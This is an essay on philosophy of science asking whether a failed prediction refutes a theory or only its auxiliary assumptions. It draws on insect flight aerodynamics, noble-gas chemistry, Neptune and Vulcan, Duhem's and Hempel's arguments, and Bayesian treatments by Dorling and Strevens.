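# Whether a failed theoretical prediction refutes a theory or only the inference drawn from it

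## How a theory comes to forbid something

A *prohibition* is a claim, drawn from a theory, that some phenomenon or capability is impossible. The prohibition on perpetual motion machines has survived every attempt to build one. Others failed when someone observed what they ruled out. When that happens, the theory may be false, or it may be true and the people who drew the prohibition from it may have misdescribed the system, simplified too much or claimed more than they had derived.

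### The calculation that insects cannot fly

In 1934 Antoine Magnan, a French zoologist who taught animal mechanics applied to aviation at the Collège de France, published a book on insect flight. He wrote in its introduction that he had applied the laws of air resistance to insects, as aircraft engineers do to planes, and that he and the mathematician André Sainte-Laguë had concluded that insect flight is impossible. They presumably compared an insect's weight with the maximum lift from an aeroplane wing of the same size and speed as the insect's wing.

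The lift on a wing in steady flow is L = ½ρU²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, U its speed over the wing, S the wing's area and C the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The physicist Ken Zetie, in *Fallet med den flygande humlan*, gives round figures for a bumblebee: a mass of almost a gram, a wing area of about a square centimetre and a flying speed of about a metre per second. With a lift coefficient of 1, the formula gives roughly 0.00006 newtons of lift, less than a hundredth of the bee's weight of nearly 0.01 newtons.

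The arithmetic is correct for a bee that glides with its wings held stiff. Bees cannot glide this way, which anyone can confirm by stiffening a dead bee's wings with lacquer.

Magnan did not believe his own result either. A few lines later he wrote that the insect does fly, and that the disagreement should surprise nobody, because the aerodynamic properties of a wing with a thick, rigid front edge and a thin, flexible rear one were still unknown. Popular versions leave this out and turn his insects into a bumblebee. The Geophysical Institute's *Bumbling Bees and Fast Flies* reports a different origin, which the Boeing aerodynamicist John McMasters traced to German technical universities in the early 1930s. The closest he had to a source was an anecdote about an unnamed Swiss aerodynamicist who did the calculation for a biologist at dinner, treated the wings as smooth flat plates, and saw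 his mistake later when he put a wing under a microscope. IFLScience's *The Strange Myth That Bees Shouldn't Be Able To Fly* favours a garbled memory of Magnan. McMasters's dates, if they are right, put the tale slightly before Magnan's book, so there may have been two origins, but only Magnan's is documented. In both accounts the man who did the calculation rejected its conclusion. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says Vortices Created by Fluttering Wings Allow Insects to Fly* still opened with the remark that any good scientist knows insects should not be able to fly.

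The obvious way to repair the calculation is to include the wing's flapping. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a wing that beats at ten times the speed of the body gains a factor of a hundred, which closes most of the gap in the bumblebee calculation. Zoologists did this with a quasi-steady model, which gives the wing, at each instant of the stroke, the force it would have in steady motion at that speed and angle. This still didn't account for enough lift. When researchers put various insects in wind tunnels, Discover reports, the conventional lift they measured was never more than half of what the animal's weight required, and often less than a third. Charles Ellington, a Cambridge zoologist, reviewed the evidence in 1984 and argued by contradiction that the model is inadequate if the greatest lift it allows is less than the average lift an insect needs to hover. Ellington made the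 same comparison as Magnan, but from the start he drew his conclusion about the model.

Part of the trouble was that an insect's wing never settles into steady motion. In *Unsteady Aerodynamic Performance of Model Wings*, Dickinson and Götz (1993) pointed out that lift and stall approach their steady values only after the wing has travelled a few chords (a chord is the wing's width from front to back), and that a fly's wing usually travels less than that in a half-stroke. In 1996 Ellington and colleagues blew smoke over a hawkmoth and a large mechanical model of one, and saw an intense vortex along the leading edge of the wing during the downstroke, strong enough to account for the missing lift. Because the wing meets the air at a steep angle, the flow separates at the front edge, curls into the vortex and rejoins the wing behind it, which lets the wing push more air downwards than it otherwise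 could. On a wing travelling in a straight line, such a vortex grows until it detaches and the wing stalls, but on a flapping wing, air also flows outwards from hinge to tip, carrying momentum out of the vortex and keeping it small and attached.

None of this touched the laws of aerodynamics. Air around a wing obeys the Navier–Stokes equation, which in dimensionless form reads

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇P + (1/Re)∇²u

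where u is the velocity of the air, P its pressure, and Re the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous effects in the flow. To assume steady flow is to set ∂u/∂t to zero, and nothing in the equation requires that. The equation also explains why the mechanical moth was informative, although, as *Charlie Ellington FRS retires* (2010) records, it flapped only once every three seconds. Re is the only place where the size of the wing, its speed and the viscosity of the air enter, so a large slow wing and a small fast one that make the same movements at the same Re produce the same pattern of flow. Ellington's group depended on the law to find what the calculation had left out. In 1998 Liu and colleagues solved the equation numerically for a hawkmoth's wingbeat, and their solution reproduced the flow that the smoke had shown.

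Even the quasi-steady method was partly sound. By 2002 Sane and Dickinson had a version that included the wing's rotation at the end of each stroke and used coefficients from a flapping model wing, and its predictions agreed closely with the measured forces. Much of the earlier error had come from using coefficients for wings moving in a straight line. Magnan had been right to blame his assumptions about the wing, though in 1934 he could not have said which of them were wrong.

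### The links between a law and a prohibition

The insect case has six links, and each can break.

1. The laws. A *law* is a general statement that a theory holds true of every system in its domain, here the Navier–Stokes equation. It can be false.
2. The auxiliary assumptions. An *auxiliary assumption* is any further premise needed to get from the laws to a prediction about a particular system, such as the bee's weight, the stiffness of its wings or the steadiness of the flow. One of these can be false, or a process that matters can be missing from the list.
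3. The mathematical representation. Theorists often replace a real wing by a two-dimensional cross-section. The substitute can lack the very feature that decides the outcome: a cross-section has no hinge to swing about and no flow towards a tip, so nothing holds the vortex in place.
4. The derivation, or an approximation in its stead. An *approximation* is a simplified stand-in for the full theory, used because nobody can solve the full theory for the case in hand. A derivation can contain a slip, and an approximation can drop terms as large as the answer.
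5. The claim in ordinary words. "A stiff wing of this size at this speed lifts less than the bee weighs" becomes "insects cannot fly". The words can cover far more than the mathematics did.
6. The observation. It can be mistaken.

Magnan wrote of the "laws" of air resistance, and Ellington's group still wrote of "conventional laws" in 1996, but both meant the steady-flow formulas, which belong further down the list. When one of these approximations fails, calling it a law makes it sound as if a law of physics has failed.

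Nobody doubted that insects fly, but McMasters supplied a case in which people should have doubted the observation. In the 1920s an entomologist walking in the mountains of New Mexico reported botflies passing him at about 400 yards a second, and the figure got into record books. The chemist Irving Langmuir calculated that this was faster than sound at that altitude, that the air pressure would crush the fly's head, and that a fly at that speed would wound a hiker like a large-calibre bullet. He then whirled a weight the size of a botfly on a thread until it looked like the blur in the report, and got about 10 yards a second. The reported speed was impossible, as he had calculated, and the sighting was wrong. Langmuir's reasoning has the same form as the bee calculation, but it was better because the reported speed was too high by a factor of forty, so he didn't need a precise model of the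 fly, and because he also tested the sighting itself.

A *refutation* is evidence that a statement is false, rather than evidence that an argument for it was bad. A bee in flight refutes the sentence "insects cannot fly". It also shows that there was a mistake earlier in the chain of reasoning behind that sentence, but not where. The physicist Pierre Duhem's argument about testing theories starts from this point. If the mistake is only in the wording, every premise may be true.

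Often the problem is *scope*, the set of systems and conditions to which a theorem or law applies as stated. The standard theory of thin wings applies to small angles between wing and air. In Dickinson and Götz's experiments, the flow broke away from the wing at angles above 9 degrees, and insects fly with their wings at much steeper angles than that. The theory remains as accurate as before for a wing at 5 degrees. Crystallographers who rejected the first quasicrystals likewise applied a sound theorem outside its scope.

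### Wrong with good reason, right without one

*Warrant* is what entitles someone to assert a claim, and it is separate from whether the claim is true. The history of noble gas chemistry, which the science writer Philip Ball recounts in *Forbidden chemistry* (2012), shows how far the two can diverge.

In 1924 the Austrian chemist Friedrich Paneth counted the unreactivity of the noble gases among the surest experimental results. He had good reason to. Henri Moissan had mixed argon with fluorine, the most reactive element known, and sent sparks through the mixture, but nothing happened. The theory of chemical bonds seemed to explain this, since the atoms have full shells of electrons and no room for more. In the 1930s Don Yost at Caltech tried to make xenon react with fluorine, but he only corroded his flasks.

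But Paneth was wrong. In 1961 Neil Bartlett found that platinum hexafluoride can pull electrons even from oxygen molecules. Early the next year, while preparing an undergraduate lecture, he noticed on a textbook graph that removing an electron from xenon takes almost exactly the same energy as removing one from an oxygen molecule. He mixed xenon with platinum hexafluoride and immediately got a yellow solid, the first noble-gas compound.

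A chemist in 1924 might have insisted that xenon would one day form compounds because he disliked exceptions in the periodic table. He would have been right, but he would have had no warrant for his prediction. Paneth had ample warrant for predicting the opposite. Bartlett had warrant for expecting a xenon compound before he ran his experiment, because he had a reagent that nobody possessed in Paneth's day. Whether a prediction comes true therefore does not settle whether there was good reason to make it. Paneth could still have worded his claim more carefully, by saying that noble gases resist the reagents then available, which is what chemists had shown.

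### Four meanings of "forbidden"

That qualification matters because scientists use "forbidden" and "impossible" for at least four different situations, and different discoveries would overturn each.

In its strongest sense, "forbidden" means *contrary to a law*. No machine creates energy, and no particle with mass travels faster than light. To get round such a prohibition, someone must show that the law is false or does not cover the case. People also apply the label wrongly. In the 1950s the Russian biochemist Boris Belousov found a mixture that turned repeatedly from clear to yellow and back. Other chemists thought this violated the second law of thermodynamics, since entropy cannot increase in both directions, and he could not get a proper paper published. But the mixture does not return to its starting state each time it turns clear again. It oscillates on the way to equilibrium and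 stops when it gets there, unless someone keeps adding fresh reagents.

Chemists also call a reaction forbidden when it is merely too slow or too rare to see. A "spin-forbidden" reaction does not conserve total electron spin, and a "symmetry-forbidden" one breaks rules that Robert Woodward and Roald Hoffmann published in 1965 about how electron orbitals can rearrange. Both kinds occur, but at lower rates. Hoffmann has said that he and Woodward claimed their rules had no exceptions, knowing that this would prompt others to look for some. A catalyst or a longer observation can reveal a reaction forbidden in this sense without changing the theory.

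Some things are *impossible by one method* but possible by another. The gliding bee is one example, and some reactions in extreme cold are others. Molecules normally need heat to get over the energy barrier between them and their products, and at four degrees above absolute zero they have almost none. In the 1970s Vitali Goldanski nevertheless got formaldehyde, under irradiation, to link into chains several hundred molecules long at that temperature. He concluded that the molecules were tunnelling, a quantum effect in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to get over, because the rate hardly changed as he warmed the sample, whereas a reaction driven by heat would have sped up. The calculation about heat was correct, but it covered only one of the ways the molecules could react.

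Last, a thing can be *impossible within a given budget* of time, energy or computation. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, cites a calculation that a detector the size of Jupiter would not register a single graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, in the lifetime of the universe, and that any improvement would make the detector collapse into a black hole. No law forbids the detection itself. Ordinary budget limits are much less strict, and a larger budget or a more efficient procedure removes them. Hossenfelder also describes proposals to get around the graviton limit by looking for traces of quantum gravity in particle colliders or in bursts of gamma rays.

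Hossenfelder divides impossible things more coarsely, into those forbidden by the laws of nature, those possible in theory but not in practice, and those not yet possible. She argues that nobody can be certain that something belongs in either of the first two groups, since "no proof is ever better than its assumptions". Her logic is hard to dispute, but it applies equally to the claims that perpetual motion is impossible and that bees cannot fly, so it does not help anyone decide which of two prohibitions to trust. That decision requires examining the particular assumptions behind each prohibition and what they rule out.

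Forecasters of AI have to make the same kind of bet. Theorists have derived limits on what neural networks can learn, and on what problems a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) can solve with the bounded computation it does for each word or part of a word. Some of these results are theorems whose proofs are not in doubt. But the public usually hears that "such systems will never do this", a claim that may rest on an assumption about how the system works or on a limit on computation that its builders can raise. Magnan could see insects flying and know that a step in his reasoning was wrong, but a forecaster who asks what a machine will do in five years has no such observation to check the reasoning against.

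## What a failed prediction refutes, as a matter of logic

Let T be a theory's laws, A the auxiliary assumptions, and P a prediction that follows from T and A together. If P is false, the argument is as follows.

1. If T and A are both true, P is true.
2. P is false.
3. So T and A are not both true.

Logicians call this form *modus tollens*, and it is valid. But its conclusion is only that T is false, A is false, or both are. A is usually a long list, since it also includes the mathematical representation and the approximations. If A contains ten assumptions, 2,047 combinations of true and false statements are consistent with the failure, and the theory is true in 1,023 of them. Some combinations are far more probable than others, but the argument gives no way to tell which.

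### Duhem's argument and Quine's

Duhem worked this out for physics in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book. One of his examples is Otto Wiener's experiment on polarised light. Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibrations in such light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Wiener deduced that, if so, a polarised beam striking a glass plate at 45 degrees should combine with its own reflection to form alternating dark and light bands. He found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light at a point depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration there. Henri Poincaré showed that if brightness depends on the average potential energy instead, Neumann's assumption fits the experiment.

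Duhem made the same point about a more famous experiment, Léon Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in air and water. Newton had supposed that light consists of tiny projectiles, which implies, with some further assumptions about the forces on them, that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. François Arago, who had proposed the test, seems to have thought that this result would conclusively refute the projectile theory. Duhem argued that it condemned Newton's whole system of optics without showing which part was wrong, and that physicists could have built a different projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel.

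Duhem meant this for physics in particular. A physiologist can cut one root of a spinal nerve to see whether the animal loses movement but keeps feeling, and can describe the result without using the theory under test. A physicist needs theory even to read an instrument. But Duhem admitted that the difference matters little logically, because a physiologist who uses a thermometer is trusting the physicists. The argument applies to any prediction that requires auxiliary assumptions.

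In 1951 the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine extended Duhem's thesis to all belief. He held that experience tests a person's beliefs together, and that a person can keep any one belief by changing enough of the others. He thought experience might lead someone to revise even the laws of logic, though he later wrote that anyone who revises them is only changing the subject. Philosophers often speak of a "Duhem–Quine thesis", but Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, separates the two claims, then combines parts of both into a version he thinks plausible.

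The separation matters because people have drawn large conclusions from the stronger claim. Laudan lists several in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, including Quine's claim that a scientist can hold on to any theory "come what may" and the view that successful theories differ from unsuccessful ones only in the talent and resources of their advocates. Laudan answers that no such claim is both true and dramatic. A scientist can keep any theory without contradicting himself, but it doesn't follow that keeping it is reasonable.

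Adolf Grünbaum, another American philosopher of science, found a gap in the strong claim. Someone who gives up A to save T no longer contradicts the observation, but he does not yet explain it. For that he needs a replacement, A′, which together with T implies what people observed. A trivial replacement is always available, for instance the observation itself. Grünbaum argued that no rule of logic guarantees a nontrivial one, so the defender of a theory has to produce one in each case. Grünbaum also offered a counterexample from geometry, in which he thought an experiment could refute a single hypothesis. *Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian theses* (1990) argues that the counterexample fails, and that Duhem never held the stronger thesis Grünbaum attacked.

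Grünbaum's demand for a replacement assumption doesn't depend on the counterexample, and only one of Duhem's two cases meets it. Poincaré supplied a replacement that would save Neumann's theory, but Duhem offered only his confidence that someone could find one for Newton's projectile theory of light.

### Uranus and Mercury

When Uranus and Mercury did not move as Newton's law of gravitation seemed to require, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet in each case. He was right about Uranus but wrong about Mercury.

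William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but earlier astronomers had recorded it as a star 17 times, so later astronomers could trace its path over a large part of its orbit. No calculated orbit fitted both the old observations and the new. According to *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016), the error grew towards 1800, shrank in the 1820s, almost vanished around 1830 and was larger than ever by the 1840s.

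Astronomers questioned nearly every assumption behind the prediction. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables of Uranus's motion, blamed the old observations, but new ones soon departed from his tables too. Others suggested that a comet had struck Uranus around the time of its discovery, that it was moving through a medium that slowed it, or that it had a massive moon. None of these explanations fit the observations. The remaining possibilities were an unknown planet or a law of gravitation that changes at great distances from the Sun.

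Le Verrier never doubted the law, and he had grounds for his confidence. Smith's *Closing the Loop* describes how eighteenth-century astronomers tested Newton's theory on the planets' small departures from Kepler's ellipses. The departures they derived from the theory agreed closely with telescope observations. By Le Verrier's time, many apparent irregularities had therefore become evidence for the law.

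Le Verrier assumed that the new planet moved in the same plane as the others and initially placed it at 38 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, as a numerical rule about planetary spacing suggested. He then worked backwards from the errors in Uranus's predicted position to the orbit that would cause them. He presented his final position on 31 August 1846, and his letter reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September. That night Galle read out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart. Just after midnight they found one that was not on the chart. Its longitude was 326°57′, less than a degree from the 325°58′ Le Verrier had predicted. By the next night it had moved, as a planet would.

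The calculation succeeded even though he started from a distance of 38 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, when Neptune's is about 30 times. A prediction can therefore succeed even when one of its premises is false, and if it fails, the failure does not show which premise is false.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's motion also departed from prediction. Its orbit is an ellipse whose perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, slowly advances around the Sun. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) gives the modern figures. Seen from the Earth, the perihelion advances by just under 5,600 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). About 5,026 of these are only apparent, caused by a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis. The pull of the other planets accounts for another 531, including 278 from Venus and 154 from Jupiter. That leaves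 about 43 arcseconds per century, a rate at which the ellipse would take some three million years to make one extra turn. The uncertainty in this remainder is less than one arcsecond, so astronomers could not attribute it to measurement error.

Le Verrier again proposed a planet, this time inside Mercury's orbit, later called Vulcan. According to *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022), it was supposed to have about a seventeenth of Mercury's mass and to orbit at 0.14 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, on a path tilted by about 12 degrees. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions an 1879 list of supposed sightings, between 1761 and 1865, of unknown bodies crossing the Sun's disc. But more than a century of searching found no such planet.

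Changing the law didn't work at first either. The American astronomer Asaph Hall showed that if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, Mercury's perihelion would advance by the missing 43 arcseconds. But with that exponent, every planet's orbit turns by nearly the same angle in each revolution, so the predictions for the other planets no longer matched observations.

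In 1915 Albert Einstein replaced Newton's law with the general theory of relativity, in which a planet's perihelion advances in each orbit by an extra angle (in radians) of

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the ellipse and e its eccentricity, a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury, a(1 − e²) is about 55.5 million kilometres, which gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, and the product is 43. Einstein had no number in this formula that he could adjust to fit Mercury, as Hall had adjusted his exponent. And because a is in the denominator, the effect is smaller for planets further out.

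### Rules for repairing a theory

Karl Popper, who made refutation the centre of his account of science, knew that a theory's defenders can always explain a failure away by adding an auxiliary assumption or blaming an instrument. He replied that scientists need rules of method as well as logic. Under his rules, a scientist may add an assumption if it makes the theory easier to test, but not *ad hoc*, merely to save the theory from a known result. Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of repairs rather than a single one. He called a repair progressive if the amended theory predicts something new and observers then find it. The series is degenerating if the theory's defenders only accommodate failures after the event.

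The Neptune hypothesis passes both Popper's test and Lakatos's. The Vulcan hypothesis passes Popper's, because Le Verrier said roughly how heavy the planet was and where to look, but it fails Lakatos's because nobody found the planet. In 1859 the two hypotheses had looked equally good, and Neptune had recently been found. Le Verrier could not have used Lakatos's test to tell which assumption was wrong, because the test gave a result only after astronomers had searched for Vulcan.

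Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, objects to the idea that Le Verrier rescued Newton's law in 1846. Popper had claimed that the motion of Uranus at first sight refuted the law, until Neptune was discovered. Bamford argues that this would be right only if astronomers had had good reason to believe that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They had no such reason, because they knew so little about the space beyond Uranus that its emptiness was merely a convenient assumption. This was Le Verrier's weakest premise, and he needed no special rule to permit him to give it up.

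Bamford's standard also gives a sensible account of Mercury. In 1859 the premise that there was nothing inside Mercury's orbit was also weak. Each search that found no planet strengthened it, and so made the failed prediction count more against the law. The searches never showed conclusively that the law was at fault, because a belt of small asteroids could in principle pull on Mercury as a planet would.

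Astronomers still have to choose between proposing a new body and proposing a new law. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), on the case for an undiscovered planet in the outer solar system, includes a section on Vulcan as a false alarm. Berche and Medina compare dark matter, the unseen mass that cosmologists invoke to explain observed motions, to Le Verrier's extra planets. They compare dark energy to a change in the law of gravitation.

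### What a theory predicts by itself

In 1974 the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that the theory of gravitation does not, on its own, predict any orbit. It relates the forces between bodies to their masses and distances. To get the Earth's orbit from it, we must assume that the Earth and the Sun are the only bodies that matter, that they move through empty space, and that no force besides gravity acts on them. Without these assumptions, the theory is compatible with any path, since some other force could always account for it.

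*Provisoes* (Hempel 1988) turns this into a general argument. If a bar magnet is broken in two and the halves are hung on threads near each other, the theory of magnetism leads us to expect that they will swing into line. A strong draught or a third magnet nearby would prevent this, and the theory does not guarantee that both are absent. A proviso is the assumption, usually unstated, that no relevant factor is present in a given case except those already taken into account.

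Hempel thought his conclusion was stronger than Duhem's. Duhem held that a large enough group of hypotheses implies a prediction, but Hempel argued that even a comprehensive set of theoretical principles implies nothing observable without the proviso. The proviso usually has to be stated in the theory's own terms, such as "force", so nobody can confirm it just by looking. It could be counted as another member of A, though an unusual one, because it concerns everything the other members leave out.

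Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, accept Hempel's main point but deny that it makes the laws of physics mere rules of thumb, true only "if nothing interferes". They contrast these laws with the rule that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature. That rule is false as it stands, because the bar may not lengthen if someone hammers on its ends as it heats. Adding "unless something interferes" saves the rule only by making it nearly empty. Newton's second law, F = ma, doesn't need such a clause, because F is the total force on the body. A magnet or friction changes F but doesn't create an exception to the law. The proviso for a planet is therefore short, requiring only that the total force on it equal the gravitational force from the listed bodies. This proviso is part of applying the law, not part of the law itself, which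 Newton stated without exceptions and which can therefore be plainly false.

Strictly, then, the failed prediction of Uranus's position came from Newton's theory together with an incomplete list of seven planets, not from the theory alone. Many other predictions credited to a theory also depend on added assumptions, and this matters most when the prediction is that something cannot happen. To show that something is impossible, a theorist has to exclude every way it could happen, whereas predicting that it will happen requires describing only one. The calculation about formaldehyde near absolute zero, for instance, depended on the assumption that molecules react only with the help of heat, which is not part of any law of heat.

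### Whether anything is ever refuted

A defender of a bad theory could misuse these points. If the prediction never followed from the theory, and the defender can always blame some assumption, it seems that no evidence could count against any theory.

Scientists sometimes protect a theory without saying exactly what went wrong. Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on tiny oil drops and found that it was always a whole multiple of one smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft did similar experiments and found smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust had settled on Ehrenhaft's drops, that they had partly evaporated, or that his battery had run down. Ehrenhaft worked hard to exclude such disturbances and still got smaller charges. According to Hempel, nobody ever fully explained them. Other physicists gradually stopped paying attention to Ehrenhaft's results because they were not generally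 reproducible, while Millikan's unit of charge held up in quite different applications.

Hempel doesn't object to blaming a failed prediction on an unspecified disturbance, but he says it cannot be a general policy, because a scientist who did it every time would leave his theory with no power to predict or explain anything. Hempel thinks that in ordinary research scientists look only for disturbances covered by some accepted theory, such as friction or a stray magnetic field. They don't look for telekinesis, since they have no theory of when it would act or how to shield an experiment from it.

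Within that limit, blaming an assumption is risky. Le Verrier's explanation for Mercury was a claim about the sky, and it was false. A repair must also fit everything else the theory already explains, and Hall's exponent did not. Physicists do sometimes give up laws. They gave up Newton's law of gravitation, and in 1957 they gave up parity, the supposed law that nature does not distinguish left from right, soon after experiments contradicted it. According to Earman and Roberts, physicists look for a new law when they become convinced that conditions stated in the theory's own terms cannot accommodate the exceptions. Some theories cannot be repaired at all. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, but there is no phlogiston, so no list of disturbing factors could complete the explanation.

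Evidence can count against a law, but a single failed prediction seldom settles the matter. Fifty-six years passed between Le Verrier's report on Mercury's orbit and Einstein's explanation, and for much of that time a competent astronomer could reasonably have blamed either an incomplete list of planets or Newton's law of gravitation.

A theory can also survive every failed prediction and still lose its value as a guide to what is possible. Suppose theorists derive ten prohibitions from a true theory, and eight of the forbidden things then happen, each because a different auxiliary assumption was false. These failures do not refute the theory. But the theory's truth is not enough reason to trust an eleventh prohibition, since the theory was also true in the eight cases that failed. Trusting the new prohibition requires some reason to think its auxiliary assumptions are better, and the theory's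 defenders cannot provide one if they can identify the faulty assumption only after each failure.

A false theory can also make accurate predictions. Newton's law of gravitation is false, yet even for Mercury, the planet it fits worst, it leaves only 43 arcseconds per century of the orbit's precession unexplained, and astronomers used it to predict the position of Neptune, then undiscovered, to within a degree. The Navier–Stokes equation was never in doubt, but for decades it was of little help in judging whether an insect could stay in the air.

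## Dividing the blame with probabilities

A failed prediction shows only that at least one of its premises is false. But people who make predictions usually have better evidence for some premises than for others, as Le Verrier had for Newton's law of gravitation. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, argue that such information turns Duhem's problem into a different one, which scientists solve daily. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, is one way to use this information.

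Let P(T) be the probability that someone gives a theory before learning of an event E, P(E | T) the probability of E if the theory is true, and P(T | E) the probability of the theory given that E has happened. Bayes' rule is

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

Bayesians, who weigh evidence with this rule, often treat a probability as a degree of belief. Someone who gives a theory a probability of 0.95 considers it fair to risk $19 to win $1 on a bet that the theory is true.

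Suppose that T and an auxiliary assumption A together rule out E, and E happens. Write t for P(T) and a for P(A), and assume that the two are independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. Let E have probability x if T is true and A is false, y if T is false and A is true, and z if both are false. Then

P(E) = t(1 − a)x + (1 − t)ay + (1 − t)(1 − a)z

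P(T | E) = t(1 − a)x / P(E)

P(A | E) = (1 − t)ay / P(E)

Dividing the second line by the third gives a simple comparison:

P(T | E) / P(A | E) = [t/(1 − t)] ÷ [a/(1 − a)] × x/y

If the theory was more probable than the assumption at the start, it remains more probable unless x and y differ enough to reverse the order.

### How checking an assumption exposes a law

Suppose a law T has probability 0.95 and a plausible but unchecked assumption A has probability 0.70. Suppose also that E has probability 0.1 in each of the three remaining combinations. The table gives the probability of each combination before and after E is observed, along with the results for an assumption with probability 0.99.

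| | Before, A at 0.70 | After | Before, A at 0.99 | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.665 | 0 | 0.9405 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.285 | 0.851 | 0.0095 | 0.160 |
| T false, A true | 0.035 | 0.104 | 0.0495 | 0.832 |
| T false, A false | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |

When the assumption is unchecked, the failed prediction lowers the probability of the law only from 0.95 to about 0.85, but it lowers the probability of the assumption from 0.70 to about 0.10. When the assumption is better supported, the same failure lowers the law's probability to about 0.16 and the assumption's only to about 0.83. The two cases differ only in how much anyone knew about the assumption beforehand.

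A good check of A can account for that difference. Suppose A has a 99% chance of passing a test if it is true and a 2% chance if it is false. One pass raises the probability of A from 0.70 to about 0.99. If E then happens, it counts heavily against the law, whereas without the test the law's defenders could reasonably have blamed A. Experimenters who check their assumptions before a prediction fails therefore expose the law to refutation, even if they are only trying to be careful.

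How thoroughly physicists need to check an assumption depends on how well supported the law is. If T starts at 0.9999 instead of 0.95, an assumption at 0.99 is still less probable than T, and the failed prediction lowers T only to about 0.99. To cast serious doubt on such a well-supported law, physicists need either more secure assumptions or several failures that don't share a doubtful assumption.

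### The acceleration of the Moon

The standard historical example concerns the Moon, which seems to speed up slowly in its orbit over the centuries. The philosopher Jon Dorling analysed the case in 1979 and returned to it in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). Pierre-Simon Laplace had derived the observed acceleration from Newton's theory, and astronomers celebrated the result. Then John Couch Adams found an oversight in Laplace's mathematics. The corrected calculation disagreed with the observations, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment.

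The prediction depended on the assumption that nothing was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Astronomers kept time by that rotation, so if it was slowing down, the Moon would seem to speed up. The tides do slow it, so the assumption was false.

Dorling gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. If the assumption was false, he put the chance of the observed acceleration at 1/20, whether or not Newton was right, because an unknown disturbance might produce almost any figure. If the assumption was true and Newton was wrong, he put the chance much lower. Most rival theories predicted no such acceleration either, and many of the rest predicted one far too large. Dorling thought that a scientist of the time would have assigned about 2% of the probability he gave to all rival theories to those that could produce an effect of roughly the right size, and he multiplied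 this by the same 1/20.

*The Duhem Problem* (2018) reports that, in Dorling's 1979 paper, these figures lower the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.8976 and that of the assumption from 0.6 to 0.003. (The formula in his later paper gives 0.8973 for the theory.) Dorling also calculated that if Laplace had been right, the theory would have risen to 0.996 and the assumption to 0.964. The chance that Newton was wrong would have fallen from 1 in 10 to 4 in 1,000, so the success would have changed the theory's probability far more than the failure did.

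In 1982 Dorling found that the factor of 1/20 cancels out of the calculation for the failed prediction, so the precision of the measurement makes no difference there. He also found that the starting probabilities affect these results less than he had thought. If the assumption starts at 0.99 instead of 0.6, the theory falls to 0.75 and the assumption to 0.165. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption falls to 0.067. In both cases the premise that was more probable at the start falls further.

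This result is due to the 2%. Suppose instead that every rival to Newton made the observed acceleration as likely as a disturbance of the Earth's rotation did. With the theory at 0.9 and the assumption at 0.99, the theory would fall to 0.08 instead of 0.75. So when an assumption is well checked, a failed prediction counts heavily against a law only if E would be reasonably likely were the law false. The table meets this condition because it gives E the same probability in all three remaining combinations.

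Dorling thinks the social sciences are often more like the table case than the Moon case. Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, but they rose. A Marxist could blame an auxiliary assumption, but rival theories had made a rise almost certain, so the failed prediction badly damaged Marx's theory.

### Strevens's formula

Michael Strevens objected in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) that the standard solution begs the question against those who think the problem has no solution. Anyone who doubts that there is a rational way to divide the blame will also doubt that there is a rational way to choose x, y and z. Strevens proposed to isolate the effect that E has merely by showing that T and A are not both true. For the theory this gives

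P(T | not both T and A) = P(T) × [1 − P(A | T)] / [1 − P(A | T) × P(T)]

The formula contains no probabilities for E. It also doesn't require T and A to be independent, because it uses the probability of A given T. The higher that probability is, the more T loses, and a theory that starts out more probable loses a smaller share of its probability. The two cases in the table follow this formula exactly, because E only ruled out the first combination and was equally probable in all the others.

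In 2005 Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied that Strevens's simplification is much stronger than it looks. His formula gives the whole effect of E on T only if E is exactly as probable when T is true and A is false as when T is false. In Dorling's example these probabilities are 1/20 and about 1/49. With Dorling's starting figures, Strevens's formula gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.78 and the assumption 0.13, instead of about 0.90 and 0.003.

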